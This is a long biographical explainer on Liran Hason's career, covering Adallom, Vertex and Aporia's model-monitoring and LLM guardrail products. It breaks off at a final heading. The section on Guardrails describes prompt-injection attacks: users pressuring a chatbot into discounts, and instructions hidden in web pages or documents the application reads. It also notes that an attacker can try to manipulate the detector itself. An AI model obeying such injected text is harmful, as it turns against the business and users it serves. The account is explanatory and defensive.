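# Liran Hason's career: from Israeli military technology and cloud security to Aporia and Coralogix

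## Who is Liran Hason, and what did he do before Aporia?

Liran Hason is an Israeli software engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded Aporia, which sold software for monitoring AI systems in use. He was its chief executive until 2024, when Coralogix bought it. Coralogix sells monitoring software for computer systems of all kinds, and Hason became its VP of AI after the purchase.

### Early projects

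The main account of Hason's youth is a single sentence in *Aporia raises $25 million Series A to make AI ethical and responsible*, an article on CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. According to the article, Hason developed a programming language in Hebrew on his own and built a system that identified people by their irises. He built the iris system in an excellence programme at the Weizmann Institute, a science research institute in Rehovot.

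Most programming languages take their command words from English, so a beginner in Israel has to write "if" and "print" in Latin letters, from left to right. A Hebrew programming language needs its own program to translate Hebrew commands into instructions a machine can run. An iris recognition system photographs the coloured ring around the pupil, converts its pattern into a string of numbers and compares that string with the ones on file. Both are ambitious projects for a teenager. CTech does not name the language, date the projects or report any test of the iris system, so it is unclear how well either worked. The same passage appears almost word for word in CTech's *AI startup Aporia in talks to be acquired*, so the two articles amount to one account.

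Hason was working as an engineer by 17, before his military service, according to *Aporia*, a founder profile from the start-up accelerator ICON.

### Unit 81 and the "Israel Security Award"

He served in Unit 81, a secret technology unit of Israeli military intelligence. Until fairly recently, the military censor did not let journalists print its name. In *Unit 81*, Shulman (2021) used interviews with veterans to describe the unit as a kind of contractor inside the army. Its "clients" are intelligence agencies that bring it a problem, and a team builds a complete working system, including hardware, to solve it on a limited budget.

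Avner Paz Tzuk, who commanded Unit 81 from 2007 to 2010, told Shulman that about ten thousand recruits a year meet the first criteria, several thousand reach the screening stage, and a few hundred end up in Unit 81 and similar units. In the entrance exams he described, examiners set a complex problem and watched how each candidate approached it. They did not ask candidates to write code, and any code they handed out was in a language the candidate had never seen. Men in Israel must serve for three years, and recruits to Unit 81 often stay longer.

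Veterans remember few uniforms, little saluting, fourteen-hour days, rival teams that sometimes worked on the same task, and strict testing. Yevgeny Dibrov, who served there from 2007 to 2010, said that a team had one chance and could not fail, because lives depended on the result. Paz Tzuk added that designers had to assume nobody could maintain the product afterwards. These accounts warrant some skepticism, since many of these veterans now run companies that benefit from the unit's reputation, and Shulman remarked that they all repeated its motto "almost suspiciously". Their success in business is easier to check. Calcalist counted roughly 100 people who served between 2003 and 2010 and had since founded 50 companies.

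The only public detail about Hason's own work there is CTech's report that he led a team that won the "Israel Security Award" during his service. This is the Israel Defense Prize, whose name can be translated either way because the Hebrew word *bitahon* covers both security and defence. The Algemeiner's *Rivlin Presents Israel Defense Prize for Final Time as President* (2021) uses both English names for the same ceremony. The president of Israel presents the prize every year to a handful of projects. The 2026 winners received it for their "significant contribution to national security", according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Prize 2026 Awarded to IDF, Mossad, ISA & Defense Industries* (2026).

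Shulman counted 37 of these prizes for Unit 81 as of early 2021, more than for any other unit. Secrecy rules forbid reporting what the unit won them for, so the work behind Hason's prize has not been described, and CTech does not give the year he won it. His share of the work is also hard to judge, because several organisations often contribute to one winning project, and the team he led may have done all of it or only part.

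### Adallom

Unit 81 also led to Hason's next job, at the security company Adallom. Assaf Rappaport, who served in the unit from 2006 to 2010, founded Adallom in 2012 with Ami Luttwak and Roy Reznik. Shulman describes a pattern in which an officer leaves the unit, starts a company and hires people from the unit, who later leave to start their own. Dibrov was Rappaport's first employee at Adallom, and Shulman names Hason as another member of the initial team.

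Adallom's customers were companies whose staff had begun to keep business data in other firms' online software, such as sales contacts in Salesforce and documents in Box. These companies did not run the servers that held the data, and they could see little of who was opening what. Adallom sold a "cloud access security broker", which CRN's *Microsoft Acquires Security Startup Adallom, Adds All-Important Policy Enforcement Technology* defines as software that ensures people use cloud applications in line with company security policy. The product went on general sale in November 2013. In the launch announcement, carried by Information Security Buzz (2013), the company promised to audit all activity in such applications and respond in real time, using "user activity heuristics", or rules of thumb about how users behave.

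Behaviour mattered because a thief may have a valid password. In CRN's *SaaS Vendor Adallom Launches Cloud Security Auditing Services*, Rappaport described an attack that his company had detected on one online service. A variant of the malicious program Zeus waited on an infected computer until the user connected to the service, then used the victim's account to search the database, so a password check would not have stopped it. Forrester's *Microsoft Acquires Cloud Access Security Intelligence vendor Adallom* gives a more ordinary example, an employee who downloads the customer database on a Friday afternoon.

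Hason's part in this was technical, by his own account. Aporia (2021), in the press release that introduced the company to the public, called him one of Adallom's first employees and said that he "led the ML production architecture", ML being machine learning. He used nearly the same words in an email to VentureBeat. The phrase is opaque to anyone outside the trade, and the Friday download helps to unpack it. (What follows is an illustration. Neither Aporia nor VentureBeat reports what Adallom's models actually predicted.)

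A programmer could try to catch the download with a written rule that raises an alarm whenever someone exports more than 5,000 customer records after three o'clock on a Friday. But that rule misses a thief who works on Thursdays, and it goes off every week for the analyst who prepares the Friday report. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Engineers train it on months of records of who downloaded what and when. It learns what is usual for each person, then scores every new download by how much it differs from that.

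In an interview with Krietzberg, host of the podcast *The Deep View: Conversations*, Hason gave the example of Amazon's list of suggested purchases. He added that such systems are "not deterministic" in the way traditional software is. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, since many of these models always return the same answer for the same input. The practical difference from traditional software is that nobody wrote the rules down, so an engineer cannot read the code to find out how the model will handle a new case.

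A system is in production when it serves real users, rather than being developed or tested. During development, a model runs on a file of old records, and a crash or an hour-long run affects only its author. Once in production, the model has to process every action by every employee of every customer and return a score in time to stop the download. The architecture consists of the programs around the model that collect the events, put them into the form the model expects, run it, act on the score, and swap in newer versions without interrupting the service. Hason told Krietzberg that before ChatGPT arrived, building even one model took large amounts of data, staff with doctorates and at least a few months.

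Observability means collecting and analysing data from a running system to see what it does and why it fails. Error counts and response times reveal many problems in an ordinary web service, but a model can fail without affecting either. Suppose one of the cloud services starts to report file sizes in megabytes instead of kilobytes. Every download now looks a thousand times smaller, so the model scores them all as harmless, and no error message appears. Engineers who track the model's inputs, and not just crashes, would spot the change the same day. In a press release, Aporia attributed such failures to engineering changes in databases and, more often, to changes in the world that the data describe. It warned that a company might not notice a failure for months.

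The release also described the Adallom architecture as serving "millions" of people. That is plausible as a measure of the company's reach. An Adallom study reported by eWeek covered more than one million business users of four cloud services between October 2013 and October 2014, and the company had most of another year to grow before its sale. It is unknown how many of those users' actions passed through a machine-learning model.

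Other biographies describe the job differently. ICON's profile adds sales to the role. WeAreDevelopers' *Liran Hason*, a developer organisation's speaker page from his time at Coralogix, gives the job a third title.

| Source | Kind of text | His job at Adallom |
|---|---|---|
| Aporia | Company press release, 2021 | Led the machine-learning production architecture |
| VentureBeat | News report quoting Hason's email | Led the machine-learning production architecture |
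| ICON | Accelerator's profile of a founder | Senior engineer, then a sales leadership role |
| WeAreDevelopers | Speaker biography | AI architect |

"AI architect" and the lead on machine-learning architecture are probably the same job, described with a more fashionable word on the newer page. The sales role fits as a later stage. Hason could have joined as a senior engineer, taken charge of the machine-learning systems and then moved into sales, a fairly common path in a young company where customers want to question someone who built the product. Each text also leaves out what would matter less to its readers. Aporia was addressing data scientists and had no reason to mention sales, whereas ICON wanted to show a founder with an "equal passion for software engineering and business management".

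That reconciliation is an inference, because none of the four sources gives the whole sequence. They also don't specify when he changed roles, or whether "led" means he managed a team or designed the system. The information in all four probably came from Hason or people working for him. Shulman's article supports his early arrival at Adallom but doesn't describe his duties.

Microsoft announced its purchase of Adallom in September 2015 and said the product would complement the security tools it already sold with Office 365. Later accounts of Hason's career, including VentureBeat's, give the price as $320 million, which Microsoft never confirmed. According to CRN, the Wall Street Journal had reported $320 million in cash that July. But Darrow (2015), in *Microsoft finalizes Adallom deal at last*, cites two sources close to the deal who gave different accounts. One said the price was $250 million,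 rising to $320 million if Adallom met certain targets, and the other said it was $250 million in total. The $320 million figure is therefore best read as the top of the range.

### Vertex Ventures

After Microsoft bought the start-up, Hason joined the investment team of Vertex Ventures, a venture capital firm that buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few will become very valuable. CTech's account doesn't mention any time at Microsoft in between or give a date for the move. ICON lists him as a Principal at Vertex, usually the rank just below partner.

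Vertex's Israeli firm was founded in 1997 and invests mostly in early-stage technology companies, according to a profile from Israel-Japan. It was an early investor in the navigation app Waze and in SolarEdge, a solar-energy company founded by Unit 81 veterans. According to Aporia's press release, Hason was involved in more than 30 investments, including Axonius, a cybersecurity company, and Spot.io, which helped businesses cut their cloud-computing bills.

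Thirty deals would be a large part of Vertex's activity during Hason's time there. CTech's *Vertex Ventures Israel* lists the firm as one of the two busiest in the country in 2018, with 11 first investments that year. At that pace 30 deals would take nearly three years, and Hason had at most about four, between September 2015 and the end of 2019. The number is possible, especially if it includes further rounds in companies that Vertex already owned shares in. But "involved in" may mean anything from leading a deal to checking a founder's technical claims. Hason himself gave VentureBeat a less exact figure, "dozens of startup investments".

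He founded Aporia in late 2019, and Vertex became one of its first investors.

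## What was Aporia founded to do, and who paid for it?

In his email to VentureBeat, Hason said that he started Aporia to adapt the best practices of production engineering to machine learning, "in the hope of transforming doubt into trust". Engineers who run a large website, for example, measure the running service and get an alert when a measurement crosses a set limit, so they don't have to rely on customer complaints to find problems. Hason credited his engineering work at Adallom and his years around start-ups at Vertex for the idea, but he did not describe a particular failure that prompted it.

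He founded the company with Alon Gubkin, who became its chief technology officer. The start-up directory Startupim gives Aporia's registration date as 4 September 2019 and lists a third co-founder, Zohar Einy, who later left. Much of the press coverage omits Einy, including Calcalist's *Aporia comes out of stealth, announces $5 million funding*, which names only Hason as founder. But *Port's Beginning*, published by the Israeli venture capital firm TLV Partners, also calls Einy a co-founder. TLV Partners was well placed to know, since it was one of Aporia's first investors and Einy had been the firm's engineer-in-residence. He went on to co-found Port, which makes internal portals for software developers.

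### From a prediction to an alert

A customer's engineer installed Aporia by adding a few lines of code to the program that ran the model. Aporia then received the model's predictions and the data behind them. It worked asynchronously, so the model could answer its user without waiting for Aporia to finish checking. Aporia said that it could therefore handle billions of predictions a day without slowing anything down. Hason was already telling reporters in 2021 that "AI needs guardrails", but this product checked each decision after it was made, so it could only warn people. The guardrails Aporia sold later could block a message.

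Banks and other firms with sensitive data could run the software on their own premises. By early 2023 customers could also connect it directly to the databases where they already stored their predictions.

The next step was to define monitors, which are tests that the software repeats on a schedule. Aporia's *Data Drift*, a page from the product's manual, explains how to set one up. The user picks the fields to watch, such as an applicant's income or credit history, then chooses a period to inspect, such as the last day, and a baseline to compare it with. Finally, the user sets a threshold, with a preview to help judge how many alerts it will produce. The threshold needs to be low enough to catch real faults, but not so low that people get too many alerts and stop reading them.

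According to *Edge#160*, TheSequence's newsletter profile of the product, the baseline could be the model's training data, a particular segment of the data, or the model's recent past. TheSequence counted more than 50 kinds of monitor, including one that ran the customer's Python code.

When a monitor crossed its threshold, Aporia sent an alert by email or through Slack, the workplace chat service. An engineer still had to find the cause. The software could show when the problem had begun, which was often before the alert, and which inputs had influenced the predictions most. The engineer might then fix a bug, change the program's logic or retrain the model on newer data. Retraining is the right fix when real-world conditions have changed, but if a data feed has broken, it teaches the model to treat the broken data as normal, so it is better to find the cause first.

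### Why a drifting model raises no error

A model will turn almost any input of the right type into a score, so the switch from kilobytes to megabytes in the Adallom illustration would not have triggered an error message. Testing before launch doesn't protect against this. Engineers usually test a model on old data they kept out of training, but according to Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the result predicts later performance only if the process that produces the data stays the same. Drift is a change in the data a model receives, or in its predictions, compared with an earlier baseline. Once drift begins, the test score is no longer a reliable guide to the model's performance.

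The obvious safeguard is to compare each prediction with what happened. That takes minutes for a film recommendation. *Data Drift*, by Fiddler, another company that sells model monitoring, notes that it can take months or years for a loan, because the borrower has to default first. Engineers can measure drift the same day, so they use it as an early sign of trouble.

Aporia's *Understanding Data Drift* describes a default "Drift Score" that uses the Hellinger distance for fields with categories and the Jensen-Shannon divergence for fields with numbers. Both measure how far apart two distributions are. The Hellinger distance is the easier one to work by hand:

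H = √(1 − Σ√(p × q))

Here p is a category's share of the baseline, q is its share of the new data, and Σ means the sum over all categories. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the baseline and the new data have no category in common. The manual doesn't print this formula, but its sample scores match the formula's results. For example, if the training data contained only dogs and half the animals in production are cats, the manual gives a score of 0.54, which is √(1 − √0.5).

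In a hypothetical example, a lender's model uses a field called "credit history", which can be good, poor or absent. One day the company that supplies the histories goes offline, and three quarters of the applications arrive without one.

| Credit history | Training data | Ordinary day | Day of the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 64% | 61% | 16% |
| Poor | 32% | 34% | 8% |
| Absent | 4% | 5% | 76% |
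| Distance from training data | 0 | 0.02 | 0.59 |

For the outage, the calculation multiplies the two shares in each row and takes the square root. "Good" gives √(0.64 × 0.16) = 0.32, "poor" gives √(0.32 × 0.08) = 0.16, and "absent" gives √(0.04 × 0.76) = 0.174. They add up to 0.654. Subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.346, and its square root is 0.59. With the threshold at 0.2, the ordinary day passes and the outage triggers an alert, even though the model returned a valid score for every applicant.

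A high score does not prove that the model is wrong. Aporia's *Prediction Drift* gives the example of a lender that launches in a richer area and sees a larger share of creditworthy applicants. The model is still right, though the business may not be ready for so many approvals.

The reverse problem, in which a model goes wrong while its drift score stays near zero, is more serious. In a recession, people with the same incomes and credit histories as last year's borrowers may start to default. The inputs haven't changed, but their relationship to default has, and the lender will learn that from repayments. Aporia's drift monitor also checked each field separately, so it could miss a change in how two fields relate, such as high earners suddenly having short credit histories, if the overall distribution of each field stayed the same. A customer could write a custom monitor for such a change,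 but only if they anticipated it.

Comparing production data with training data also fails to reveal a bias that a model learned in training if the two sets of data are similar. Aporia's publicity often cited one example of bias, an Amazon recruitment tool that discriminated against women. A customer worried about bias would have needed the separate monitors Aporia offered for it.

### The loan case

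In April 2021, Hason told VentureBeat about his favourite example, a customer whose model predicted whether loan applicants would repay. The firm that provided credit histories had changed the layout of its data without telling anyone, and the model began to approve and refuse loans without good reason. Aporia sent an alert the same day. Hason said that without the alert, the lender would have found out a few months later, when borrowers began to default.

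The story was different in February 2022, when CTech quoted Hason as saying that one of a financial customer's information providers "was not available". The model had no credit history to work with, so it refused the applicants. He added that without a system like Aporia's, the customer would not have noticed for a long time.

These may be two incidents, or one that Hason told more loosely the second time, since a new layout can make a credit history unreadable and leave the model with the same gap as an outage. The wrong approvals in the 2021 version make a single incident less likely, because they fit scrambled data better than missing data. Neither article names the lender or quotes anyone who works there. Hason didn't tell either outlet how many people the fault affected, or what happened to those the model had turned down before the alert.

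The 2022 version is the better argument for monitoring, although Hason did not develop it. A bad approval eventually shows up as a default, but an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses never gets a loan, so the lender's repayment records never reveal the mistake. A sudden fall in the approval rate would reveal it, and a monitor on the model's predictions can catch that fall within a day.

Lenders had another reason to examine their models, because regulations can require them to explain a decision to the applicant. In February 2022 Aporia added a feature that showed how much each input contributed to a prediction and how changing that input would change the result, according to the company's announcement, carried by BigDATAwire as *Aporia Raises $25M to Ensure Responsible AI* (2022). In a case like Hason's, the feature should have pointed the engineer to the credit history.

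### Rivals and early customers

Calcalist reported Aporia's claim that its product was the first customisable monitoring platform for machine learning. VentureBeat listed three rivals in 2021. WhyLabs was the closest, since it was also building a product to monitor and troubleshoot models. Monte Carlo worked on data reliability, and Domino Data Lab said it could keep models from becoming biased or getting worse.

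When asked what set Aporia apart, Hason pointed to his team's experience. This was reasonable, because the mathematics was available to everyone. Fiddler's product, for instance, measures drift with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the population stability index, and Aporia offered both. A small company could still compete on how quickly customers could start using its product.

In September 2021 Aporia released a free version that a data scientist could set up without talking to a salesperson. In its announcement, which AIwire published as *Aporia Launches Self-Serve Machine Learning Platform Open to Public* (2021), Aporia promised installation in under five minutes and criticized other vendors for making buyers go through a complicated sales process before they could try a product.

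The free version makes Aporia's growth figures hard to interpret. In April 2021 the company had roughly a dozen users at more than 11 very large companies, or about one person at each, which sounds more like trials than wide adoption. By February 2022 it reported 600% growth in customers over six months and "hundreds of leading companies", among them the insurer Lemonade and the software firm New Relic. Nearly all of those six months fell after the free launch, so many of the new customers may not have been paying. The announcement doesn't separate paying customers from free ones or give any revenue. *Aporia ML Observability Platform*, an undated listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, prices one tier of the product at $25,000 a year.

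Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, agreed that companies needed such a product. He told SiliconANGLE (*Aporia raises $25M to grow its AI observability platform*, 2022) that existing tools for monitoring storage, networks and hardware could not really look into AI models, and that a model could lose its accuracy in days or months, depending on the field.

### The investors

Aporia announced its seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares, on 6 April 2021. It raised $5 million, with Vertex Ventures and TLV Partners as the lead investors. Hason had worked at Vertex. Einy had been on the investment team at TLV Partners, according to Team8's *Zohar Einy*, so each firm was backing a former colleague. Investors at this stage often have little to judge besides the founders, and knowing them well is a sensible reason to invest. But those ties make the round weaker evidence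 that strangers found the product convincing.

Aporia's smaller backers included Yevgeny Dibrov, who had worked with Hason at Adallom, and Nadir Izrael, who had founded the security company Armis with Dibrov. Both invested their own money. Armis later appeared in Aporia's announcements as a customer.

In February 2022, ten months after the seed round, Aporia raised $25 million in its next round, the Series A, five times the seed amount. Tiger Global, an American investment firm, led the round. Samsung Next, an investment arm of the electronics company, joined it, and Vertex and TLV Partners invested again. John Curtius, a partner at Tiger Global, praised Aporia's "unbelievable growth".

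Tiger Global had also reportedly told its investors that it was moving away from late-stage companies and towards Series A and B rounds, as Mathews (2022) noted in Fortune the day before Aporia's announcement. It was therefore looking for companies of about Aporia's age. It was investing quickly, too, and had put $150 million into another Israeli start-up, CHEQ, a day earlier.

Verdict, a business technology site, puts the Series A at $22 million and adds an investor called Tal Capital, without explaining the difference. The higher figure has better support because it comes from the company and is repeated by the law firm that represented Vertex and TLV Partners in the deal. The higher figure and the seed round total $30 million.

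Hason planned to spend much of the money on hiring. Aporia had 16 employees in April 2021 and 20 when it announced the Series A, and he told Calcalist that it would have 60 to 65 by the end of 2022, including salespeople in the United States. In April 2022, the company named Tim Tyrrell, who had worked at IBM and Domino Data Lab, as its head of sales (Aporia, 2022).

It's unclear how close the company came to its target. In an undated interview with TechRound, Aporia said that its team had "nearly tripled in the past year". The interview also mentions a significant expansion in the United States, which suggests a date after the Series A, and tripling from 20 would have brought the company close to 60. But CTech reported only 25 employees in December 2024, shortly before the company's sale and five more than when it announced the $25 million. Either Aporia grew to roughly the planned size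 and then lost more than half its staff, or the tripling refers to an earlier and much smaller team.

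## How did Aporia turn to the reliability of language models?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Any programmer can send a question to such a model over the internet and show the reply in an app, without having to train a model. Hason told Krietzberg that this raised the number of people who could build an AI application from about 40,000 data scientists in the United States to millions of software engineers. Aporia had built its monitoring product for the data scientists.

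Alerts were also of little use when the new applications failed, because a user could act on a wrong answer before anyone corrected it. A lender alerted to a broken model the same day can still review that day's loans, but a traveller who gets a wrong answer from an airline's chatbot may buy a ticket a minute later.

### From alerts to intervention

Aporia (2023) announced AI Guardrails on 27 September as a product that sits between the language model and the user and controls the model's responses in real time. Much of the announcement still described the old business. Aporia promised alerts and a single view of everything the models were doing, and called itself an "observability and performance platform". Two days later, SiliconANGLE's *Aporia adds protection against AI hallucinations* (2023) reported that the new product was still in limited testing.

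Aporia published an account of its move from observability to "AI control" on 15 February 2024, according to *February 2024 Summaries* (2024) from Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs. On 7 March, Aporia (2024) called itself "the leading AI control platform". It also expanded Aporia Labs, a research group under Gubkin whose new rules would reach customers automatically. Hason compared the work to firewalls, which also have to keep up with new attacks. In late May, two weeks after OpenAI launched its multimodal model GPT-4o, Aporia extended Guardrails to audio and vision. By July it offered more than 20 ready-made policies, and customers could add their own, according to an announcement in AIwire (2024).

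In CTech's interview *Quickfire round*, Hason said of Aporia, "we are the practical guardrail." The company still sold observability at the time, so the word "guardrail" doesn't show when it turned to language models.

### One message through Guardrails

When a shop's chatbot uses Guardrails, Aporia checks a customer's question before the customer sees any answer. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to language models, published a guide to setting this up, with one group of policies for prompts and another for answers. In the guide's examples, a question about the weather goes through, but a message with a greeting and an email address violates a policy against personal data. Aporia responds to that message with the instruction "block" and a replacement text stating that it found personal data.

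The setup in the guide runs the prompt check while the language model is working on its answer, and holds the answer back until the check is finished. This saves time, but the email address has already gone to the model by the time Aporia blocks the message. A company that wants to keep personal data away from an outside model has to choose the slower setting, which finishes the check before the model receives the prompt.

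The prompt check also looks for prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make it ignore its intended instructions. The attack works because the model receives the shop's instructions and the shopper's message together as text, and the message can be worded as an instruction. TIME's *Aporia Guardrails* (2024) gives the example of users who pressure a chatbot into giving them a discount. An attacker can also hide the instruction in a web page or document that the application will later read, where a check limited to the shopper's message would miss it. Hason told Krietzberg that Aporia's customers usually chose to block these attempts, show a warning to use the system responsibly, and log the message for investigation.

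If the question about the sofa passes, the model writes an answer. Many business applications first search the company's documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Here, those passages would include the shop's delivery page. The model may still write that the sofa will arrive tomorrow when the page lists a two-week wait. This is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Hallucinations happen because the model builds its answer from words that are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can still be false.

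Plausible hallucinations do more harm than the "surreal or bizarre" kind that SiliconANGLE described. Hason's example was Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger a refund policy that did not exist. The passenger took the airline to a tribunal and won about C$800. Hason overstated the loss when he spoke of the airline "losing a lot of money", but he thought the damage to its brand mattered more. In late 2026, leading models still differed widely in how often they guessed when they lacked the relevant fact.

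Aporia therefore checks the answer as well, comparing it with the source passages and the shop's own rules. The shop decides in advance what happens when a check fails. It can replace the whole answer with a prewritten text, or have Aporia's software rephrase the answer without the faulty part.

The rules cover true statements too. Hason described a retailer whose chatbot told a customer that it had no one-day delivery, then added that its biggest competitor had offered it since 2020. He presented this as a hallucination, but nothing in his account suggests that the answer was false. The retailer didn't want its chatbot to advertise a rival. He had also seen a customer-service chatbot recommend shares when a user asked whether to buy Tesla or Nvidia.

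### Small models as detectors

Aporia used more language models to check whether an answer agreed with a delivery page. A list of forbidden words can catch swearing, and a simple pattern can catch most email addresses, but neither can make that comparison. Hason told Krietzberg that the company had trained its own models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters each. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of them. Each of Aporia's models checked for one kind of problem, such as prompt injection or an answer that the source documents do not support. The company called the set its "multiSLM Detection Engine", where SLM stands for small language model.

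A small model can check a bigger one because checking is the easier task. When a chatbot says how long a sofa takes to arrive, the small model only has to determine whether the delivery page supports that answer. This also limits the check, because an answer that faithfully repeats an out-of-date page will pass.

Announcing its 2024 test results, Aporia said that dividing the work among small models made the checks faster, that the models were easier to debug, and that a fault in one would not bring down the system. The system would keep running, but if the injection detector failed, the other models would not do its job. On Aporia's blog, Shoshani (2024) compared the small models with a large language model and a human as judges, and preferred the small models for their accuracy and speed. A human would be too slow for most live conversations.

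### The published test figures

Those results came out on 17 July 2024. Aporia (2024) reported that its detectors caught 98% of hallucinations, compared with 94% for GPT-4o and 91% for NeMo Guardrails, a rival product from Nvidia. The average delay was 0.34 seconds, and nine out of ten checks took 0.43 seconds or less.

Aporia ran this comparison itself and didn't state in the announcement what questions it used, who decided which answers were false, or how it set up the rivals. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so how well it detects hallucinations depends a good deal on the instructions it gets. Seven weeks earlier Aporia had given its detection rate as 94%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aporia introduces real-time guardrails for multimodal AI applications* (2024). The detectors may have improved by July, or the test may have been different. It is also unclear what Aporia counted as a hallucination,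 since in its March announcement it had used the word for "discriminatory, untrue or NSFW responses", and an obscene answer is much easier to spot than a wrong delivery date.

The most important missing number is the false-alarm rate, the share of good answers that the detectors wrongly flagged. A detection rate means little without it. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) shows why with a one-line guardrail that blocks every prompt and therefore scores 100% on a test made up only of dangerous prompts.

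In an invented example, a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 300 are false. The detector catches 90% of the false answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Good answers | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| All answers | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

The detector is useful because it cuts the share of false answers among those that pass from 3% to about 0.3%. But nearly two thirds of its flags are mistakes, because good answers far outnumber false ones. Raising the detection rate to 98% would catch another 24 false answers but would not reduce the 485 false alarms. Extra policies add more false alarms. If 20 policies each wrongly flagged 0.5% of good messages, independently of one another, together they would flag almost 10%.

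A wrongly blocked answer looks to users like a broken chatbot. Engineering teams therefore treat a guardrail's false alarms as bugs in the product, according to hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*. The article describes typical guardrails as simple checks that take a few milliseconds. Aporia's took about a third of a second, roughly a hundred times as long, but that is still tolerable when the language model itself may need several seconds.

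A better test would run several detectors on the same labelled answers and report both missed errors and false alarms. Sardana (2025) compared five detection methods in six applications that answer questions from documents, and found that some consistently caught wrong answers with few false alarms. This makes Aporia's general approach more credible but doesn't confirm the 98% figure, because Aporia's detectors were not among the five. The study also isn't fully independent, because its code is in a repository owned by Cleanlab, which sells one of the methods.

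Aporia also used two honours in its publicity. The World Economic Forum named it a Technology Pioneer in 2023. Plushcap's list dates Aporia's blog post about this to 19 July, two months before the company announced Guardrails, and the Forum's *Aporia Technologies* describes only the monitoring tools. TIME put Guardrails on its list of the 200 best inventions of 2024 and named the insurer Munich Re and the car-rental company Sixt as early clients. TIME's *How We Picked the Best Inventions of 2024* (2024) describes how the magazine gathered candidates from its own journalists and from online applications, then judged them on originality, efficacy, ambition and impact, but it doesn't mention any testing. Both honours helped people hear about Aporia, but neither is evidence that Guardrails worked.

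### Using AI to watch AI

When Krietzberg first interviewed Hason, in 2023, Hason was against building safeguards out of AI. Krietzberg recalled that Hason had considered the idea but dropped it because such safeguards might have the same problems they were supposed to fix. Hason thought deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input, made more sense. But by July 2024, Aporia was promoting a set of language models as its main advantage.

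Krietzberg raised this with him in the March 2025 podcast episode. Hason answered that a lot had changed, and that his research team had found it could not identify hallucinations effectively without AI. He said his "mindset" was the same. He still wanted safeguards to be as deterministic as possible, and where they were not, he wanted observability so that engineers could at least see what had gone wrong. The customer also kept full control over what happened after a detector flagged a problem.

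This is a reasonable change of position. In the new design, the response to a flag is deterministic, so every flagged answer gets the same replacement text. But a shop still can't be sure that the detector will flag the right answers, which is what Hason had worried about in 2023. His old objection is weaker now, though, because a detector that only returns a verdict can't invent a refund policy, and one trained separately for a single task may not make the same mistakes as the chatbot. The detector can still misjudge an answer, and since it is a language model that reads text from strangers, an attacker can try to manipulate it too.

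The objection applies most strongly to rephrasing, because when Guardrails rewrites a bad answer, the software may introduce a new mistake. If it substitutes a prepared text instead, a person has already approved the full wording. Hason did not discuss this difference, but he said that no safeguard works 100% of the time.

### The "GenAI chasm"

Hason's main commercial argument was that companies were building AI applications but were afraid to release them. In June 2024, he named this gap between pilot and launch in *The GenAI Chasm* (Hason, 2024). GenAI is short for generative AI, which produces text or images. He gave the example of an imaginary firm with more than 200 ideas for AI applications but only enough developers to work on 15. In the pilot phase, 14 of the 15 don't work as intended, and only one goes live.

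He gave Krietzberg similar numbers for real companies. A typical large business told him it had 200 to 300 possible uses for AI, with five to a dozen in progress and one or two in use. He said it was easy to build an application that works 80% of the time, but a public company would not risk its brand on one.

Both sets of numbers come from Hason, who was selling the remedy, and the real companies were ones that had agreed to talk to him about it. His imaginary firm also drops most of its ideas, at least 185, because it has too few developers. A guardrail could help only with the 14 that fail in the pilot. In the same interview he said that companies do release applications that may hallucinate, because they expect the benefits to outweigh the risk. The gap is therefore smaller than the word "chasm" suggests. But the worry about reliability was real. TIME cited a McKinsey survey in which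 nearly a quarter of organisations said that inaccurate generative AI had already harmed them.

In the blog post, Hason also argued against the easiest alternative, writing better instructions for the model. He pointed to studies in which a model's accuracy fell as its instructions got longer, so adding a rule after every mistake may cause new mistakes. This is a good reason not to put 50 rules in one prompt, but it gives a company that needs only three rules little reason to avoid this approach.

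### Hason on risk and regulation

In his CTech interview, Hason said that AI "could be the best thing that happened to humanity" and could also be the worst. His hopes were mainly about medicine. He told Krietzberg that he had built his iris-recognition model in 2007, and that researchers later tried the same technology to diagnose a type of cancer earlier than doctors could at the time. His fears at that point were mostly about harms that had already happened or were close. He told CTech that American companies were screening job applicants with chatbots trained mostly on American accents, which put Israeli, Indian and Chinese applicants at a disadvantage. When Krietzberg asked what concerned him most, he talked about people who mistake a chatbot for a real person, and about a teenager who had died by suicide after conversations with one.

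He thought governments, company leaders and the engineers who build the applications shared responsibility for preventing such harm. He called the EU's AI Act "a tremendous step in the right direction" and expected it to affect the United States too, because American companies with European customers already follow the EU's privacy law. But he warned that a badly designed law could create paperwork without making any system safer, and wanted regulators to learn the technical details before writing rules.

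He also told CTech that once regulation exists, companies need tools to carry it out. This is true, since a law against discriminatory answers has no effect on a chatbot until somebody builds a check for them. Aporia sold such checks, so the argument also served its commercial interests.

Krietzberg asked why the companies that develop AI models don't build the safeguards themselves. Hason replied that much of the risk depends on who is using the model. OpenAI cannot know which of a customer's documents are confidential, the current price of a sofa, or which competitor a shop doesn't want mentioned. This is a strong argument for letting each business set its own rules, but a weaker one for buying guardrails from a third party, because a business could also write its own checks or use tools from the model's developer.

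The conversation then turned to artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. Hason said that safeguards would be "much, much, much more needed" once it arrived, and that human oversight would be mandatory. He was still optimistic, and compared AI with social media, which had caused many problems that society had managed to deal with. He accepted that guardrails would have to be adapted and was certain his team would be among the first to adapt them. He did not explain how a detector with 13 billion parameters would evaluate the output of such a powerful system.

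## What happened when Coralogix bought Aporia, and what has Hason done since?

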